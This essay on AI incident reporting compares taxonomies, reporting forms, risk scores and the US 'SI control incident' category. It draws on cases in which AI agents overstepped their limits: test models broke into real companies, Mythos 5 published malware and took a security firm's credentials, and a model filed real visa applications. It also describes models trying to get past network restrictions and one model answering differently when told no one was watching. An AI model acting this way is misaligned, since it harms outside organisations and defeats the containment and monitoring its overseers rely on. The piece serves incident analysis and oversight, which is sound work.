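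OWASP's definition of injection covers accidents as well as attacks, because it doesn't require an attacker. OWASP recognises that a user can set off an injection unintentionally, for example by pasting in a document without knowing it contains an instruction. ATLAS defines injection as something "an adversary may craft", so an analyst using that definition would have to look for whoever wrote the document.

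### What confused people who reported flaws

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems that developers, security bodies and incident databases run for reporting problems with AI. The number of fields ranged from 7 in one OpenAI form to 53 in MITRE's. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academic researchers, the largest group, and nine people who worked for AI developers. Some of the security researchers tried early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found.

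Many of the problems were with single words:

| Wording in the early form | Why it caused trouble | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| "Real-world" incident | It did not clearly separate harm that had happened from harm that might | Asked whether harm had already occurred |
| "Autonomy" | It could mean the AI's autonomy or a person's | Added definitions that appear when the user points at a term |
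| "Policy violations" | It sounded as if the reporter were admitting to breaking rules | Changed it to "potential policy violations" |
| "Stakeholders affected" | It was unclear who had been harmed | Added a list of options and space to name them |

Some confusion arose because the form asked which factors, such as training data or a developer's hidden instructions, caused a flaw. Academic researchers pointed out that outsiders often can't know this, especially if the system is closed.

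The definitions in Longpre and colleagues' paper show why people from different fields misunderstand one another. The paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference it gives is that safety engineers commonly use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability". A safety engineer and a security professional could therefore file the same problem under different terms, and both terms would be correct.

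The final form avoids asking reporters to choose between these words. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the question about abuse material stops the normal report and directs the reporter to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers to the other two questions determine the type of report:

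| | Someone could use it maliciously | Nobody could use it maliciously |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

This design is clever because most people can say whether somebody was harmed, even if they have never heard the word "hazard". The researchers kept "real-world" as the name of one type of report even though users had found it confusing, but people filing reports no longer have to choose that label.

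The question about malicious use works less well for agents. The answer depends on what somebody could do with the flaw, regardless of what anybody intended. Anthropic's test models broke into real companies by accident, but the break-ins count as security incidents because a criminal could use a model that attacks real systems. If an agent deletes its user's files by mistake, the reporter might classify the deletion as a real-world incident or a security incident, depending on whether they can think of a way for a criminal to exploit the flaw.

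The study is better evidence of which words confuse people than of whether the new form works. Its participants were mostly experts from North America and Europe, and the researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads people to file more reports or classify them more consistently.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

Most of these standards were designed for cases where a person attacks a system through a fixable flaw. The flaw in Cursor fits that pattern well because someone could hide an instruction in a project, the agent would follow it, and the company could protect users by changing the editor.

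The pattern fits less well when the agent is the actor. Lutra Security's page on the folder flaw refers to what "a malicious agent" could do. An agent that obeyed a hidden instruction, or tried too hard to finish its task, could do the same thing, and "malicious" would describe a motive it may not have had. The motive hardly matters to the victim, so Hugging Face was right to write of an "attacker" in July, although the attacker turned out to be a set of test agents. OpenAI could not use the word as easily because the agents were its own.

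VERIS handles unintended events better than ATLAS. It includes error as a type of action, and misconfiguration as a type of error. An analyst could use it to record the mistake that put Anthropic's test agents online, the hacking that followed and the data that the victims lost. But it has no natural place to record that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and carried on. OWASP's list for language models comes a little closer with "excessive agency", which covers damaging actions by a system that has more permissions or independence than it needs, whatever caused the model to go wrong. This category still directs attention to the permissions, even though Anthropic found that some models behaved much better than others with the same access.

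Risk formulas can fail when nobody meant any harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. Suppose an inexperienced user accidentally gets an AI to write a program that spreads by itself. An analyst might rate the vulnerability at 0.8 and the impact at 0.9, but the threat at 0 because the user had no bad intentions. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0, which indicates no risk, while adding them gives 1.7.

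Guru and colleagues at Anthropic therefore add the parts of their own score, ARiES, which runs from 0 to 100. It combines what is known about the person, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. ARiES rates the people who misuse AI and the techniques they use, not flaws in software, so it can't replace CVSS. The researchers also applied it only to accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity, so it is still untested on an agent that attacks someone during its developer's own tests. OWASP's AIVSS project stays closer to CVSS by adjusting a flaw's score for features of an agent, such as its autonomy and access to tools.

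### Flaws that appear only some of the time

A CVE record normally states which versions of a product have the flaw. The hook flaw in Cursor, for example, affected only versions before 3.0.0. A model's behaviour can't always be divided by version. In Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, a firm note from the operator was enough to stop the model from acting against the real company. The model itself was the same, so a record that called it "affected" or "fixed" would have to specify its instructions as well as its version.

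Longpre and colleagues make a similar point about disclosure, writing that models "lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states". They add that many companies offer models only over the internet, where users may not know which version they are using and can't reproduce a problem once the company has changed something. They found only two CVE records related to machine learning, apparently counting only flaws in models themselves. It was easier to assign CVE numbers to the flaws in Cursor because they were in the editor rather than in a model.

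Rare behaviour also makes a repair hard to confirm. If a model does something harmful in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in 100 runs is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A developer who changed nothing would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of a clean result. The developer would need about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, and at that rate the developer would need about 6,000.

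CVE is still useful for incidents that involve models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, which could be given a CVE number and patched like any other. The patch would close that route, but it wouldn't make the agents less likely to look for another. Longpre and colleagues' form can record some of what a CVE number leaves out, because it has a field for how common a problem is and an optional field for statistical evidence.

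### Is it enough to describe the effects?

Defenders of the existing standards can argue that the standards don't need to name the cause of an incident. A victim has to replace stolen credentials whether a criminal, a careless agent or a model under test took them. Hugging Face could usefully describe the intrusion it suffered before it knew whose agents were responsible.

Guru and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all of which matched a category in version 18 of ATT&CK. The result is weaker because the researchers had chosen accounts with enough detail to match, but it still shows that attackers who use AI mostly do things that security teams already have names for.

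The same study also shows a gap in ATT&CK's categories. One group of attackers used an AI agent to carry out much of a spying campaign by itself, and the researchers gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, above the median of 16 but no more than some low-risk attackers used. It stood out because its agent linked the techniques together and decided what to do next, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly related to the risk score (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match).

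MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced version 20 of ATT&CK in October 2026, which added techniques that involve AI, so the gap may now be smaller. But even a complete list of techniques would describe only what an agent did. The reply is therefore persuasive for victims, who need to repair the damage, but much less so for developers, who have to decide whether to patch a program, close a connection or retrain a model.

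## Should everyone use one vocabulary?

Developers, victims, regulators, database editors and journalists want different things from an incident report, so one set of labels is unlikely to suit them all. They would probably gain more from recording the same facts than from using the same labels. Legal terms are the main exception, because a company that operates in several places has to satisfy every definition that applies to it.

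### What a standard could improve

Shared definitions make it possible to combine reports from different sources. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach American reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Reports from air traffic staff make up 7% of the database and add information to another 7%. Merging these reports must be easier because everyone agrees on what a bird strike is. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times.

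A standard would also make it harder for companies to choose a flattering label. Anthropic described its break-ins first as mainly an operational failure and later as misaligned behaviour. A category based on what the models did could have stayed the same while the company investigated the cause.

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, proposed a category of roughly this kind. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence") as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. The limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident,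 whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, though one event can be both.

The new category covers events that cybersecurity terms describe badly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model used the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The model had gone beyond the task's intended limits without hacking anything.

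### Why a standard might fail

Incident categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on AI methods and created before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Editors can revise the categories, but this makes new records harder to compare with old ones.

The American term, "SI", may become outdated even sooner. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the agencies apply "SI" to agents that companies are training and testing now. Hoefer calls this "the administration's terminology", and a later administration could drop it. Researchers would then have to search for both "AI incident" and "SI incident" to find records of much the same systems.

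Reporting systems also have different purposes. Wei and Heim distinguish systems that help an industry learn from those that hold companies responsible, and find that few do both well. American aviation has a voluntary system for learning, run by the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of 800 companies, so the design doesn't guarantee participation. A system for learning needs a broad category that includes near misses, while a regulator that can impose fines needs a narrower one, so a shared threshold for "incident" would be wrong for at least one of them.

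Companies may also learn to avoid a label that has consequences. Hoefer notes that a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is for preventing the next incident. Wei and Heim describe how some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The exemption seems to have failed because it was badly designed rather than vague, so even a precise definition needs somebody with the power to correct it.

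"Uninstructed" could become a similar loophole, because a company might argue that a broad instruction to hack gave an agent permission for whatever it did. The agencies also treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed. An investigator may therefore have to rule out a hidden instruction before using the label, which makes it less suitable for a first report than it appears.

### Definitions and taxonomies

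Sidhu and colleagues would reconcile conflicting legal definitions but let several taxonomies coexist. New York's law is an example of reconciling definitions. An earlier version based its definition on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators then adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so developers can apply one test in both states. But New York also copied the gaps in California's definition, which doesn't cover stolen model weights when nobody is hurt, for example.

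A shared vocabulary would not make governments want the same reports. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the think tank GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU about it. GovAI considers this a weakness in the reporting rules. The two governments would have to agree on how much harm justifies a report, which is a political decision.

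The second half of the argument holds for taxonomies that only help researchers. One taxonomy can sort an event by harm and another by technical cause without conflict. The argument fails when putting an incident in a category creates a duty. The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different types of incident, so people who disagree about an incident's type may also disagree about its deadline. The American agencies suggest that some of their practices may depend on an incident's severity, and they list severity scores as future work. If companies later have to use those scores, regulators will need to reconcile them as carefully as they would a definition.

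Some definitions can safely differ. The OECD and the AI Incident Database disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident, but neither imposes a legal duty. If both recorded whether anyone was harmed, a researcher could sort their entries by either definition.

### Recording the facts first

Fixed fields would let an editor record an event before anyone agrees on its name. Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template does part of this. Reporters describe what the system did without explaining the cause, and mark dates and the scale of harm as known, estimated or unknown. An ID links follow-up reports to the first, so readers can see what changed.

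The template would need additions to cover the incidents of 2026. It has no field for barriers or routes out of a test, its list of intended uses has no entry for evaluations, and its list of harms does not include unauthorised access. Ezell and colleagues also recommend that investigators have an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools.

The record below adapts the template to Anthropic's package-registry case, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software during a test. "Known" means Anthropic stated the fact without hedging, and "unknown" means the answer is not in the post named in that row.

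| Field | Entry | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction given | Break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to search. | Anthropic, July | Known |
| Safeguards | Filters and the usual monitoring were off. The model still had its safety training. | Anthropic, July | Known |
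| Barrier present | None between the test machine and the internet | Anthropic, July | Known |
| Access path | An open connection, a disposable email address, a registry account, a malicious package, and credentials from a system that installed it | Anthropic, September | Known |
| Systems reached | The public registry, 15 systems that ran the package, and a security company's database | Anthropic, September | Known |
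| What left | The security company's credentials, but no model weights | Anthropic, July | Known, but unknown for the other 14 systems |
| Harm | Malicious code on real systems and unauthorised access to one company's infrastructure | Anthropic, July | Known, but the cost is unknown |
| Number of runs | One, with a single copy of the model | Anthropic, September | Known |
| Time online | About one hour | Anthropic, July | Estimated |
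| Detection | Anthropic found the incident on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. | Anthropic, July | Known |

Every row relies on the account of the company whose model caused the incident. Anthropic has published the transcript, which lets outsiders check what the model did, and has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. The security company and the registry could confirm other rows from their own logs, and an editor should add them as sources if they do.

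### Three labels from one record

Different users could justify different labels from these entries:

| User | Label the record supports | Label it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Incident tracker | "AI incident", because the model's actions harmed a real company | "Sandbox escape", because there was no barrier between the test and the internet |
| The security company's own team | "Credential theft through a malicious package" | "Targeted attack", because the model did not choose the company |
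| Journalist | "AI under test published malware and broke into a company" | "Rogue AI", because the record contains no instruction that the model disobeyed |

The team that ran the test would need a different label. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar treats Anthropic's disclosure as another version of the containment problem he had seen at OpenAI. "Containment failure" is a useful label for engineers who have to close the connection, but it does little to help the security company that has to replace its credentials.

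It is less clear whether "control incident" applies. Nobody told the model to publish anything on a public registry, and the agencies give exploiting a misconfiguration as an example of what the category can include. But the prompt allowed any method, so a company could argue that the model had followed its instructions. A tracker's editor can use the record to identify this disagreement, but not to settle it.

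The fields also require some judgement. The registry had blocked some email providers, and Mythos 5 looked until it found one that the registry accepted. An editor could call the registry's email check a barrier, but "sandbox escape" would still be wrong because the check was not part of the test environment.

### What the record leaves open

The record has no field for what the model believed. Anthropic's July account relied on the model's own statements about its beliefs, and the company later regretted relying on them. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it no outside observer would see the answer. Studies of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

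An editor can still report what the model wrote as fact, but any claim about what it intended is an interpretation. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". A journalist could cite this to defend the word "rogue", because it suggests that the model recognised an unwritten limit. But the model then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation.

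Fixed fields also can't make up for logs that nobody has kept or searched. Anthropic's July search missed the January break-in, so even a perfectly completed form would have given the wrong number of incidents that month. In the registry case, the best evidence of what left the other 14 systems is probably in their owners' logs.

Companies also withhold facts they know. Anthropic did not name the security company, and in July it said it could not release transcripts of the other incidents because it had to protect the organisations affected. That is a reasonable explanation, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is leaving something out to protect others or because it suits the company. A fourth mark, "withheld", with a reason beside it, would at least separate what the company won't publish from what it doesn't know.

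### Who could adopt a shared record

The American agencies' definitions are voluntary, but NIST could bring them into wider use. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future tasks include updating the agency's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and working on sharing information about incidents. The guidelines would be a natural place for fields about barriers and instructions, because the October document already builds on them.

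The White House may produce a different vocabulary. Hoefer reports that its new Super Intelligence Force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and has asked a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design the reporting process. The task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which cover more than control incidents. Unless the two efforts use the same form, developers may have to classify the same event twice for the same government.

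Journalists are free to ignore all of these terms. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, covered the October document within days for the news site SecurityWeek. The headline used "rogue" instead of "SI control incident", which readers will probably find easier to understand. The agencies may need to choose a plainer term if they want journalists to use it.

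At a meeting hosted by Finland and Norway on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary international pilot for sharing AI incident reports. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), participants could begin by agreeing on categories and on which details to record, then test ways to exchange reports. Governments and businesses that use AI would contribute reports, which could include near misses. This would make the records less dependent on developers, although users seldom have access to a model's logs. The hosts announced expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

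Editors of the public databases could act sooner by adding fields for the barrier and the access path to every new record of an agent incident, and marking them "unknown" where necessary. For Anthropic's three July incidents, they could have filled in both fields on the day of the disclosure.
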